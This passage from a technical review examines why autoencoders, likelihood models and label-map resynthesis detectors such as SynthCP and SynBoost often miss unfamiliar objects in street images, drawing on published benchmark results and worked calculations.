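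Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute this to the simplicity of the images. They took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, which made them progressively simpler, and the likelihood rose each time. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood was also strongly correlated with how far ordinary compression software could shrink an image. They therefore subtracted the compressed size L(x), also in bits per value:

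S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

With this correction, Glow's AUROC on house numbers rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which is closer to the problem of unseen objects on a street because it contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects. AUROC there rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with a version of PixelCNN. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

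Another explanation relies on the fact that the most probable outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but real sequences contain about 600. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that unusually high values can also count as suspicious. The test worked in several of the difficult cases.

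Simple images can score misleadingly well on both likelihood and reconstruction error. In experiments by Yamaç and colleagues, a variational autoencoder's squared error was almost nine times larger on sharp photographs than on heavily blurred ones, and its average AUROC on blur was 13.3%. In Kratz's test, foggy images also had smaller errors than sunny ones.

Simplicity doesn't explain the motorcycle well, however, because spokes, pipes and handlebars aren't simple. A detector that also flagged unusually small errors might catch fog, but it would miss a motorcycle whose error is ordinary. Shared parts, perhaps helped by a long code, more plausibly explain why the models can reproduce unseen objects.

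### Proposed repairs

The proposed fixes try to limit what the decoder can reconstruct, add a second score, or change the training loss. Most have improved results on small or uniform images. None appears to have a published test on unseen objects in street scenes.

Gong and colleagues added a memory to the autoencoder in a system called MemAE. The memory holds N learned codes, m₁ to m_N, which represent common patterns in the normal data. The decoder never receives the code z of the input image. Instead:

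1. MemAE compares z with every code in the memory and gives similar codes larger weights.
2. It sets small weights to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
3. The decoder receives the weighted sum ẑ = Σ wᵢmᵢ.

MemAE should therefore reconstruct an unfamiliar image as a blend of a few normal patterns. Gong and colleagues used 100 memory entries for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, and also tested surveillance video. In a later medical comparison by Cai and colleagues, MemAE raised AUROC from 67.5% to 69.6% on one set of X-rays, but lowered it from 85.9% to 82.6% on the tumour scans and from 82.6% to 63.9% on another set of brain scans. A plain autoencoder with the best code length did better than MemAE on all of them, although Cai and colleagues seem to have chosen that length using the test results. For street scenes, a memory of whole scenes would need an enormous number of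 entries, while a memory of small patches might again supply the parts needed to reconstruct a motorcycle.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, kept the autoencoder and changed the score. They added the distance between the image's code z and the average code μ of the training images:

score = α · √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) + β · reconstruction error

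Σ describes how widely the training codes spread in each direction, so a given distance counts for more where normal codes vary little. The weights α and β put the two terms on a similar scale. This score would catch the point (1000, 1000) in the earlier example, because its code is far from all normal codes. It may miss a mixture of classes, because the mixture's code can lie close to the average.

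With one MNIST digit as the normal class, the combined score improved AUROC for eight of the ten digits. AUROC rose from 77.8% to 83.6% for the digit 8, but fell from 92.0% to 80.2% for the digit 5. Denouden and colleagues had autonomous vehicles in mind, but left natural images and multiple normal classes to future work. The closest evidence from street scenes is Kratz's test of Deep SVDD, whose distance score performed better than reconstruction error in real rain but worse in town centres.

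*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* changes the training so that good reconstruction of one image has a cost elsewhere. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy and defines a probability density from it:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, makes the probabilities add up to one. If the network reproduced everything well, Z would be huge and every normal image would have a low probability. Raising the probability of normal images therefore also requires large errors on other images. The paper reports that the resulting network is much less likely to reproduce outliers. Bouman and Heskes cite this method as an example of a constraint that ordinary training lacks. But the method turns the autoencoder into a likelihood model, and such models have had trouble with simple images.

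UniAD (You et al.) is designed for data with many normal classes. It reconstructs features rather than pixels, using a network already trained on ImageNet to extract them. When it reconstructs the features at one location, it can't use that location or its neighbours, which makes direct copying harder. It also learns to remove noise from the features, and its decoder uses learned patterns that don't depend on the input. One UniAD model reached an AUROC of 96.5% on all 15 factory categories, almost the same as separate models. With five normal classes from CIFAR-10, it averaged 87.2%. This is encouraging for varied data, but ImageNet also contains animals and vehicles, so the "unfamiliar" classes were not new to the network that supplied the features. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) continues this work with a narrower, noisy code and reports better results on four benchmarks.

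The most recent repair is the "push-pull" training of Yamaç and colleagues. It alters a normal image s slightly to obtain s̃, passes s̃ through the network to obtain ŝ, and adds this loss to the usual one:

loss = d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

Here d is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image, and the second pushes it away from the altered one. If the alteration has size 2 and α is 1, a network that copies the altered image has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4, while one that restores the clean image has a loss of 0. The group also trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using the same loss.

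With seven normal digits, push-pull training raised AUROC from 70.4% to 72.2%, and the second autoencoder raised it to 81.6%. With one normal class from CIFAR-10, the full method averaged 71.7%, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 69.6%. For the CIFAR-10 result, the group chose which version of each network to keep by using a validation set with anomalies, which a developer without anomalies could not do. The two-stage detector also missed some lookalikes. When it was trained on 4, 5 and 7, 87% of the 9s were flagged by neither the image error nor an additional error between codes.

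The largest gains were on damaged photographs. AUROC for rain rose from 44.0% with a plain autoencoder to 95.8% with the full method, although the training alterations included only blur, noise, resampling and compression. The full method would therefore be better suited to detecting bad weather than unfamiliar objects.

Yamaç and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only alterations close to those used in training. Blur and noise don't turn a car into a motorcycle, so training with them doesn't guarantee that the network will stop reproducing motorcycles.

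## Why is a small unseen object hard to find in the reconstruction error?

Even if a generator reproduces an unseen motorcycle badly, the detector may miss it. If the detector averages the error over the whole image, a small object hardly changes the score. If it scores each pixel separately, ordinary things such as leaves and road markings can have errors as large as the object's.

### Averaging over the image

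Take an object that covers 0.83% of the pixels, the average share in BDD-Anomaly. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, that is a square of about 87 by 87 pixels. Assume that the error is 0.02 on normal pixels and ten times as large, 0.20, on the object. The mean error of the image is then

0.9917 × 0.02 + 0.0083 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0215

Without the object it would be 0.0200, so the object raises the score by about 0.0015. But normal images also differ from each other, because some streets contain more detail than others. Assume that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. The object then raises the score by 0.3 standard deviations. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart,

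AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.3, AUROC is about 58%. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the detector would flag only about 9% of the images that contain the object.

If the object fills 14% of the image and the other assumptions stay the same, it raises the score by 0.025, or five standard deviations, and AUROC exceeds 99.9%. For an AUROC of 95%, the object would have to fill about 6.5% of the image.

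All the error values here are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much normal images vary. For photographs of identical products in the same position and light, the scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.0005. The object covering 0.83% of the image would then raise the score by three standard deviations, for an AUROC of 98%. But even in manufacturing, *An Encoder-Decoder Based Approach for Anomaly Detection with Application in Additive Manufacturing* (2019) warns that signs of a local anomaly may be "buried in noise and averaged out". Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, describe the same problem in driving video, using the example of a distant collision. They add models that track other road users, but these can't help with an object the tracker doesn't recognise.

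As a car approaches an object, the object becomes easier to detect, but the car has less time to react. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the area the object covers in the image. An object that covers 0.12% of the image at 50 metres would cover 6.5% at about 7 metres. *Energy-based Models for Video Anomaly Detection* (2017) reports a similar delay with a surveillance camera. The system at first missed a cyclist who was small and surrounded by pedestrians, and detected him only several frames later.

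### Object sizes in the benchmarks

Chan and colleagues measured the total share of anomalous pixels in several datasets. The last column of the table is calculated from that share, using the assumptions above.

| Dataset | Anomalous share of all pixels | Average size of one anomalous region | AUROC under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 0.12% | 0.08% | 51% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 51% |
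| BDD-Anomaly | 0.83% | 0.55% | 58% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 4.12% | over 99.9% |

The same whole-image detector could therefore look useless on LostAndFound and almost perfect on images like those in RoadAnomaly21. Region sizes also vary widely around these averages. In BDD-Anomaly, their standard deviation is 1.84%, more than three times their mean, so a few large regions probably raise the mean above the size of most others.

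These benchmarks score pixels, so averaging over the image doesn't affect their published results. Large objects still count for more because they contain more pixels. In RoadAnomaly21, objects cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one of the largest counts as much as 80 of the smallest. A detector could miss many small objects and still get a good pixel score. Chan and colleagues therefore also use measures that count detected objects regardless of size.

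### Patches and resolution

A detector can avoid averaging over the whole image by using only the patch with the highest error. Nguyen and Meunier (2019) do this with patches of 16 by 16 pixels in *Anomaly Detection in Video Sequence with Appearance-Motion Correspondence*. In the example above, a patch inside the object has an error of 0.20, regardless of the size of the image.

But a single bad patch in a normal image is now enough for a false alarm. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 3,600 separate patches of this size. Suppose that one normal patch in 1,000 has an error above 0.20, and that the patches are independent. The probability that a normal frame contains at least one such patch is

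1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Neighbouring patches of the same tree are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, the detector can work only if normal patches with large errors are extremely rare.

Many detectors also shrink the image before reconstructing it, which removes detail and blends thin objects into the background. An object still covers the same share of the image, but it spans fewer pixels. At the 66 by 200 pixels that Amini and colleagues used, an object covering 0.12% of the image would measure about 4 by 4 pixels.

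Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, tested the effect of resolution on images from robots in tunnels, corridors and a factory. Their autoencoders always received 64 by 64 pixels. One received the whole frame, shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels. Another received patches cut from the frame at full resolution, and the detector averaged the errors of these patches. Some of the AUROC values were:

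| Anomaly | Whole frame, shrunk | Patches at full resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted camera or dirty lens | 100% | 90% |
| Mist | 95% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar floor mats | 85% | 59% |
| Person | 67% | 51% |
| Puddle | 63% | 72% |
| Screws on the floor | 48% | 55% |
| Tape stretched between walls | 48% | 25% |
| Hanging cable | 44% | 60% |

Detection on the shrunken frames worked well for changes that affect much of the image, but was no better than guessing for screws, tape and cables. Full resolution helped somewhat with screws and cables, but made most of the large anomalies harder to detect. Detection was worst for mist, because a small patch of it has little contrast and is easy to reconstruct.

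Averaging the patch errors probably limited the benefit of full resolution, since it again dilutes the error from a small object. Mantegazza and colleagues got slightly better results when they used the 70th to 80th percentile of the patch errors instead of the mean. But an object that appears in only 1% of the patches can hardly change that value either.

### Normal regions with large errors

Scoring each pixel separately removes the dilution. But the calculation above unrealistically assumed that all normal pixels have the same error. If 5% of them have a larger error than the object, the pixel AUROC is still 95%, but a threshold low enough to mark the whole object also marks about six normal pixels for every object pixel, so precision is only 14%. On real street scenes, the autoencoder that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did much worse than this.

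Fine detail can cause large reconstruction errors even in normal images. *FAIR* (2023) compared factory images with their reconstructions and found that the errors on normal images were mostly in fine detail, while the errors on defective images were in both coarse and fine structures. It attributes the errors on normal images to the way the network shrinks the image internally and to the squared-error loss. In *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2022), one model raised false alarms on normal pictures of cables and transistors, where brightness changes rapidly from pixel to pixel.

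Foliage, fences and gravel also have fine detail, so they should cause similar errors. Signs and reflections differ from one street to the next, so a network can't easily predict them from the surroundings. Night images contain random sensor noise, which remains in the error if a model reconstructs the scene without it. These are inferences from how the models work, but a researcher could check some of them by calculating the mean error for each labelled class in BDD100K.

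An object can also have a small error even when the model fails to reproduce it at all. Suppose a grey crate with a brightness of 0.45 lies on a road with a brightness of 0.40, and the model replaces it with plain road. The error at the crate is only 0.05. If the model also draws a white lane marking one pixel too far to the left, the error at the marking's edge could be 0.50.

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, studied this effect by placing a disc of uniform brightness in each healthy brain scan and simulating a model that removes the disc perfectly but blurs the rest slightly. Even with little blur, average precision fell sharply for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that includes the average brightness of brain tissue, about 0.45. Texture made no difference, since randomly shuffling the pixels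 inside the disc gave about the same result as a plain disc of average brightness.

Better reconstruction does not always make the object easier to find. Meissen and colleagues also trained real autoencoders of different sizes. When the models received the healthy scan, so that the disc could not appear in the output, the larger ones did slightly better because they made fewer errors on normal tissue. When they received the scan with the disc, the larger ones did worse because they also reproduced more of the anomaly. The group suspects that this problem is less severe in colour images. Colour would make a red crate on a grey road easier to find, but it would not help with a tyre.

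### Adjusting for the expected error

Some normal images are harder to reconstruct than others, and a detector could take this into account. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) point out in *ARES* that using a single threshold on the squared error amounts to assuming that the errors of all normal samples come from the same distribution. They found that this assumption was wrong even for an autoencoder trained on all ten MNIST digits, where an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8.

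ARES compares each image with similar training images:

1. It finds the ten training images whose latent codes are closest to the code of the new image.
2. It takes the median of their reconstruction errors as the error to expect.
3. It subtracts this median from the new image's own error.
4. It adds half of a second score, which is high when the new code lies in a sparser region than the codes around it.

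The result of the third step is

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² − median of ‖n − n̂‖² over the neighbours n

An image with an error of 0.10 gets a value of 0.08 if its neighbours' median error is 0.02, but only 0.04 if that median is 0.06.

ARES raised AUROC from 80.0% to 93.3% with nine normal digits and one unfamiliar one, but only from 71.0% to 72.5% on small pictures of clothing with nine normal classes. Goodge and colleagues also report that with many normal classes, the density score alone usually worked better than the corrected error. So some of the gain probably comes from the codes rather than from the correction.

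ARES depends on clean training data. When 1% of the training images were anomalies, its AUROC on digits fell from 93.3% to 52.4%. With 500 neighbours instead of ten, it was 68.9%. This would be a problem for a developer who collects street images without checking each one for unusual objects.

Goodge and colleagues did not test ARES on street images. Applied to whole images, it could compare a leafy avenue with other leafy avenues, which should reduce the variation among normal scores. If it halved the standard deviation in the dilution example, AUROC would rise from 58% to 66%, which is still poor. ARES might work better on patches, because it could compare foliage with foliage. But it would then need neighbours for every patch, and a patch of a motorcycle might resemble a patch of a car.

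### Other measures of the difference

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small windows instead of single pixels. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, used it to find defects in materials. For a window p in the image and the corresponding window q in the reconstruction,

SSIM = (2μ_p μ_q + c₁)(2σ_pq + c₂) / ((μ_p² + μ_q² + c₁)(σ_p² + σ_q² + c₂))

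Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance and σ_pq is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows have a similarity of 1, and a low value indicates an anomaly. This measure is less sensitive than a pixel comparison to small shifts at an edge and more sensitive to changes in texture.

On images of nanofibres, using SSIM instead of pixel error for both training and scoring raised AUROC from 68.8% to 96.6%. The ordinary autoencoder also removed the defects from its reconstructions, but the pixel error did not show them clearly. *Rethinking Medical Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2024) isolates the effect of scoring by applying both measures to the same reconstruction. In its example, SSIM revealed much more of a large tumour than pixel error did.

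SSIM may be less useful on streets than on fibres and woven fabrics, which have regular textures that an autoencoder can learn. Suppose the model blurs a patch of foliage with a variance of 0.04 into a flat area of the same mean brightness. With Bergmann and colleagues' constants, c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.03, the similarity is 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. The similarity is 0.99 for a window inside the grey crate that the model replaced with road. SSIM would therefore rate the foliage as far more anomalous than the crate.

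In Nguyen and Meunier's study, the test most similar to filming from a vehicle used a shaking camera inside a train, where the light changed drastically and moving passengers counted as anomalies. Without their motion-prediction network, average precision was 38.0% for the worst-patch pixel error and 80.8% for SSIM over the whole frame. GANomaly had 19.4%. On two sets of videos from campus cameras, however, SSIM's AUROC was about one percentage point lower than the worst patch's. SSIM thus seems to help when shaking makes pixel comparisons unreliable, but this test provides little evidence about small objects on a road.

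Other measures compare features from a network trained on a different task. *Enhancing reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detection in brain MRI with model and metric ensembles* tested measures on artificial defects in brain scans and found that LPIPS, which compares such features, and the contrast part of SSIM worked best. The detector can also reconstruct the features instead of the pixels. *A Survey on RGB, 3D, and Multimodal Approaches* (2024) describes one such method, DFR, which extracts features from each region at several scales and trains an autoencoder to reproduce them. The anomaly map shows where the original and reconstructed features differ.

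Features could distinguish a tyre from asphalt of the same colour, which pixel errors can't do. But adding features to the training loss is not enough if the detector still scores pixels. Bergmann and colleagues tried this, and it helped on only one of their three datasets. None of these measures can find a perfectly reproduced object or determine which differences matter to a driver. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) argues that road markings and varied surfaces make some reconstruction errors inevitable outdoors, so a detector can't treat every visible difference as an anomaly. Some later methods train a network to distinguish anomalies from other differences.

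### Hidden objects and familiar parts

A low score is sometimes reasonable. If a parked car hides three quarters of a motorcycle that would otherwise cover 0.55% of the image, the visible part covers only about 0.14%. That part may be a wheel or a mirror, which a car also has. In the extreme case, the train in the test by Habib and colleagues, the object isn't visible at all.

Similar classes, such as riders and pedestrians or trains and buildings, cause a different problem. If the model accurately reproduces the features an unseen object shares with a known class, the low error correctly indicates a familiar appearance. But the object is labeled novel because of its class, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. The distinction can still matter for driving, since a train, unlike a building, moves.

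Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between classes such as car, van and rickshaw are unclear. Partly for this reason, they created a separate test for obstacles, in which the detector must find anything on the road that a car can't drive over, whether or not its class is known. For tests that withhold classes, researchers could report results by the visible size of the object and exclude objects that people can't recognise in the image. This would separate the detector's real misses from labels that no detector could match.

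## Does rebuilding the image from predicted labels work better?

An autoencoder can reproduce an unseen motorcycle because details of the photograph pass through its code. In 2019, two Swiss groups built detectors that block these details by reducing the photograph to a map of predicted classes. A generator then creates a new street scene from the map alone. This method, called resynthesis, found unseen objects better than the autoencoders in the same tests, but its basic form did little or no better than simple scores taken from the segmentation network. The version that did much better also used uncertainty measures and examples of objects outside the known classes.

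### From photograph to labels and back

A resynthesis detector works in three steps:

1. A segmentation network assigns a known class to every pixel of the photograph x, which gives a label map ŷ.
2. A generator G paints an image x̂ = G(ŷ) from the label map.
3. A comparison step looks for places where x and x̂ show different things, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

The generator is a conditional GAN, meaning a GAN that generates an image to fit a given input. It learns from photographs x paired with correct label maps y. The discriminator receives the map along with the image, so it can penalise an image that looks realistic but doesn't fit the map. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, write the objective as

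min over G, max over D of: E[log D(y, x)] + E[log(1 − D(y, G(y)))]

If a wooden crate lies on the road and the segmentation network labels it "road", the generator paints road in its place, so the crate is missing from x̂. If the network labels it "car", the generator paints something car-like with the outline of a crate. It can't copy the crate in either case, because it receives only the wrong label and the outline.

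With 19 classes, the label map needs about 4.2 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an ordinary colour image, but it still holds far more data than the short latent codes of most autoencoders. The generator is limited by its training, since it has learned to produce only the known classes. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a code that is long enough to reconstruct buses but too short to reconstruct motorcycles.

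The drawback is that normal objects also change when the image is rebuilt. The map records where a car is but not its colour, so a red car may be rebuilt as a blue one. An autoencoder has a small error on most normal pixels, but a resynthesised image can differ from the photograph almost everywhere, so subtracting one from the other is useless. The comparison has to ignore the car's colour and still detect the missing crate, which is much harder than the comparison an autoencoder needs.

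### Training a network to notice wrong labels

Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) rebuilt images from predicted label maps in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, after finding that autoencoders tended to produce a "lower-quality version of the input image", whatever it contained. They support this finding with example pictures rather than measured errors, as do Habib and colleagues, who later saw much the same with GANomaly.

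The labels come from one of two segmentation networks, PSPNet or Bayesian SegNet, both trained on BDD100K. The generator is pix2pixHD, an existing conditional GAN, trained here on Cityscapes. A "discrepancy network" then compares the photograph with the resynthesised image. A network pre-trained on ImageNet extracts features from the two images at several scales. The discrepancy network correlates these features position by position, combines them with features of the label map, and outputs a score for every pixel.

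This network needs examples of mislabelled objects, but the group didn't want to train it on unknown objects. They made the examples from Cityscapes:

1. They took the correct label map of an image and picked some objects in it at random.
2. They gave each of these objects a different known class, also at random, so that a car might become "person".
3. They generated an image from the altered map.
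4. They trained the discrepancy network to mark the pixels of the relabelled objects.

A car labelled "person" stands in for an unknown object that the segmentation network has mistaken for a person. Lis and colleagues relabelled only foreground objects, so the detector might have learned to flag everything in the foreground. They show a picture in which it doesn't flag correctly labelled people, but they don't report how often this happens.

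### Results on Lost and Found and Road Anomaly

The group tested the detector on two sets of images. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues recorded the older set to test obstacle detection with stereo cameras, and presented it in *Lost and Found* (2016). It contains 112 video sequences from 13 street settings, with 37 kinds of obstacle, such as a pallet and a football. They annotated every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, outlining the obstacles precisely and the free road roughly.

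Lis and colleagues collected the other set, Road Anomaly, from the web. Its 60 images show animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near roads. The objects are more varied than those in Lost and Found, but the set is small. In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) say the labels are also inconsistent, because a rock on the road counts as an anomaly while a similar rock beside the road counts as normal.

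With PSPNet, the detector reached an AUROC of 82% on Lost and Found and 83% on Road Anomaly. It reached 93% when scored only on the road area of Lost and Found, where a small autoencoder trained on patches of road reached 86%. An uncertainty measure, based on how much four separately trained copies of PSPNet disagreed, reached 57%.

The comparison supports a narrower claim than Lis and colleagues' conclusion that resynthesis outperforms autoencoders. Their only autoencoder baseline was their own re-implementation of an older method. It had a hidden layer of 20 units, worked on 8-by-8-pixel patches and had learned only road texture. They didn't test an autoencoder trained on whole street scenes.

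The fall from 93% to 82% shows that the detector had more trouble with the rest of the scene than with the road. Some of its apparent errors were reasonable. In one image it flagged a roadside rubbish container, an unusual object that the Lost and Found annotators had not marked as an obstacle. In others it flagged known things that looked different from the training data, such as an unusual fence and a dark sky.

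It also missed objects that resembled a known class. The segmentation network labelled some animals "person" and a load of hay "vegetation", and the discrepancy network detected no discrepancy. It might also miss the tiger that another segmentation network labelled "person". Lis and colleagues reply that the label map still contains an obstacle there. This is a fair defence when a car would brake for either class, but the detector has still failed to identify the object as unfamiliar.

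### Better generators and simpler comparisons

Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea in *This is not what I imagined*, with worse results. They trained their comparison network on pairs of small patches. Matching pairs consisted of a real patch and its resynthesised version, while mismatched pairs consisted of a real patch and a synthetic patch with different classes.

The detector was tested on 100 street images containing boats or snow, which are not Cityscapes classes. It had to find the boats and snow, as well as any pixels that the segmentation network had misclassified. Its best version reached an AUROC of 54.7%, barely above chance, and a version that used the GAN's own discriminator for the comparison reached 46.2%. The entropy of the segmentation network's class probabilities reached 72.6%.

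Haldimann and colleagues report that their GAN produced low-resolution images and that its training never converged. Slight differences in brightness between the photograph and the synthetic image always triggered a detection. The study therefore mainly shows how much the approach depends on the generator.

Xia and colleagues used a newer generator, SPADE, in a detector called SynthCP. For unknown objects they did without a trained comparison network. They ran the segmentation network on both images and compared its last-layer features f at each pixel i:

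score = 1 − (fᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x̂)) / (‖fᵢ(x)‖ ‖fᵢ(x̂)‖)

The score is zero if the two lists of features point in the same direction. A red car and a blue car should have similar features, since the segmentation network has learned to label both "car".

Flaws in the generated images still caused false alarms, so the group added a filter. Wherever the segmentation network's highest class probability p exceeds 0.999, the filter replaces the score with 1 − p, which is almost zero. The table compares SynthCP with three detectors that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested on StreetHazards, the dataset of simulated streets with unusual objects.

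| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Highest probability | 87.7% | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| SynthCP without the filter | 81.9% | 46.0% | 8.1% |
| SynthCP with the filter | 88.5% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 26.5% | 10.6% |

SynthCP did far better than the autoencoder, even without the filter. This is the most direct evidence that rebuilding a scene from labels works better than rebuilding it from a compressed code. The comparison isn't clean, though, because SynthCP benefits from a segmentation network trained on labelled images and the autoencoder doesn't. MaxLogit, which Xia and colleagues did not include, beat SynthCP on all three measures without rebuilding the image.

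The filter also weakens the case for resynthesis, which was supposed to catch objects that the segmentation network mislabels with high confidence. Any pixel that the network labels with more than 99.9% confidence now gets a score near zero, whatever the generator produces there.

### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues designed the Fishyscapes benchmark so that developers could not tailor a detector to the anomalies in the test. They keep most images secret, and developers submit a program for them to run. The benchmark has three parts:

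- **Fishyscapes Lost & Found** reuses real images from Lost and Found, with 100 public images for validation and 275 hidden ones for testing. The team labelled the whole scene and removed sequences in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, since both are known classes.
- **Fishyscapes Static** consists of Cityscapes images with pasted objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes. It has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones. Some have synthetic fog, so that a program can't find the objects by comparing each image with a stored original.
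- **Fishyscapes Web** uses pasted objects too, but the team planned to collect new ones from the web every three months. A detector therefore faces objects that were not available when its developers submitted it.

A detector might recognise pasted objects by traces of the pasting, so the real images serve as a check. The real images are also harder because their objects are smaller. Random guessing has an average precision of 0.3% on the hidden Lost & Found images and 2.5% on Static.

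Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, ran SynthCP's published code with their own segmentation network on the public Fishyscapes images and on Road Anomaly. The values are average precision:

| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Fishyscapes Static | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 6.0% | 14.2% | 20.6% |
| SynthCP | 6.5% | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| MaxLogit | 18.8% | 28.0% | 24.4% |

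On the real images from Lost and Found, SynthCP's extra components raised average precision by only half a percentage point over the simplest baseline. MaxLogit's average precision was almost three times SynthCP's. SynthCP did slightly better than MaxLogit on Road Anomaly, where the objects are larger.

Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the detector of Lis's group with a better segmentation network and a better generator. These changes alone raised its AUROC on the original Lost and Found images from 82% to 93%, but its average precision on the hidden Lost & Found images of Fishyscapes was only 5.7%. The two tests use different selections of images and labels, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a detector can easily have a high AUROC and a low average precision when anomalous pixels are this rare.

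### SynBoost: adding uncertainty

Di Biase and colleagues developed SynBoost after noticing that a segmentation network can fail on an unknown object in three ways:

- **It assigns one wrong class to the whole object.** In their example, the network labels a bird "person".
- **It breaks the object into several classes.** A dog becomes a patchwork of person, vegetation and terrain.
- **It merges the object with the background.** Boxes on the street receive the same label as the street.

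When the network gives a bird or a box a single wrong label, it is often very confident, so uncertainty measures miss the object. Resynthesis can find it because the generator draws a person or an empty street in its place. The network is uncertain about the dog and gives it a patchwork of labels. A simple uncertainty measure can detect this, but the generator can't draw anything sensible from those labels, which Di Biase and colleagues argue makes the differences harder to find. One reason may be that the generator also draws badly wherever the labels of ordinary objects are ragged, so a badly generated patch does not indicate an unknown object.

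SynBoost therefore gives its comparison network three additional maps. Two of them measure how uncertain the segmentation network is at each pixel, where p(c) is the probability of class c:

entropy: H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

softmax distance: D = 1 − (highest p) + (second-highest p)

If a pixel on the dog has probabilities of 0.5 for "person", 0.4 for "vegetation" and 0.1 for "terrain", then H is 1.36 bits and D is 0.9. For a pixel with 0.99 for "road" and 0.01 for "sidewalk", H is 0.08 bits and D is 0.02.

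The remaining map, the "perceptual difference", compares features of the photograph and the resynthesised image. The features Fᵢ come from several layers of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and Mᵢ is the number of values in layer i:

V = Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) · ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x̂)‖₁

The final anomaly score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and these three maps.

The group also changed the training data. Swapping the labels of known objects imitates only the case of the bird, where the whole object gets one wrong class. It also uses hand-made label maps, but the detector has to work with predicted ones. So they added the "void" regions of Cityscapes, which contain things that fit none of the training classes, and trained the comparison network to mark them as anomalies. They acknowledge that this means SynBoost loses the advantage of not needing outliers in training.

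### What each addition contributed

Di Biase and colleagues measured the effect of these changes on the public Fishyscapes images, averaging over five training runs. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it. AP is average precision.

| Version | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt detector of Lis's group | 6% | 48% | 8% | 63% |
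| SynBoost's comparison network, label swaps only | 15% | 63% | 14% | 57% |
| With void regions in training | 39% | 64% | 38% | 51% |
| With the three maps as inputs | 58% | 66% | 57% | 41% |
| With the three maps averaged into the score | 55% | 40% | 62% | 26% |

Void regions brought the largest gain in average precision, 24 percentage points on both sets. Using the maps as inputs added another 19 points on both. Averaging the maps into the score slightly lowered average precision on Lost & Found but greatly reduced false alarms at high detection rates. Standard deviations across runs reached 9 points in average precision and 18 in FPR95, so small differences in the table mean little.

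On the hidden images, SynBoost was much better than plain resynthesis:

| Detector | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Web AP | Web FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 16.6% | 39.8% |
| Rebuilt detector of Lis's group | 5.7% | 48.1% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 51.3% |
| SynBoost | 43.2% | 15.8% | 72.6% | 18.8% | 61.3% | 18.9% |
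| Outlier head | 30.9% | 22.2% | 84.0% | 10.3% | 64.0% | 18.8% |

The outlier head is an extra output of a segmentation network. It is trained with images from outside the known classes and doesn't use reconstruction. It did better than SynBoost on pasted objects and worse on real ones. SynBoost also has the practical advantage that developers can add it to a finished segmentation network without retraining that network and risking lower accuracy.

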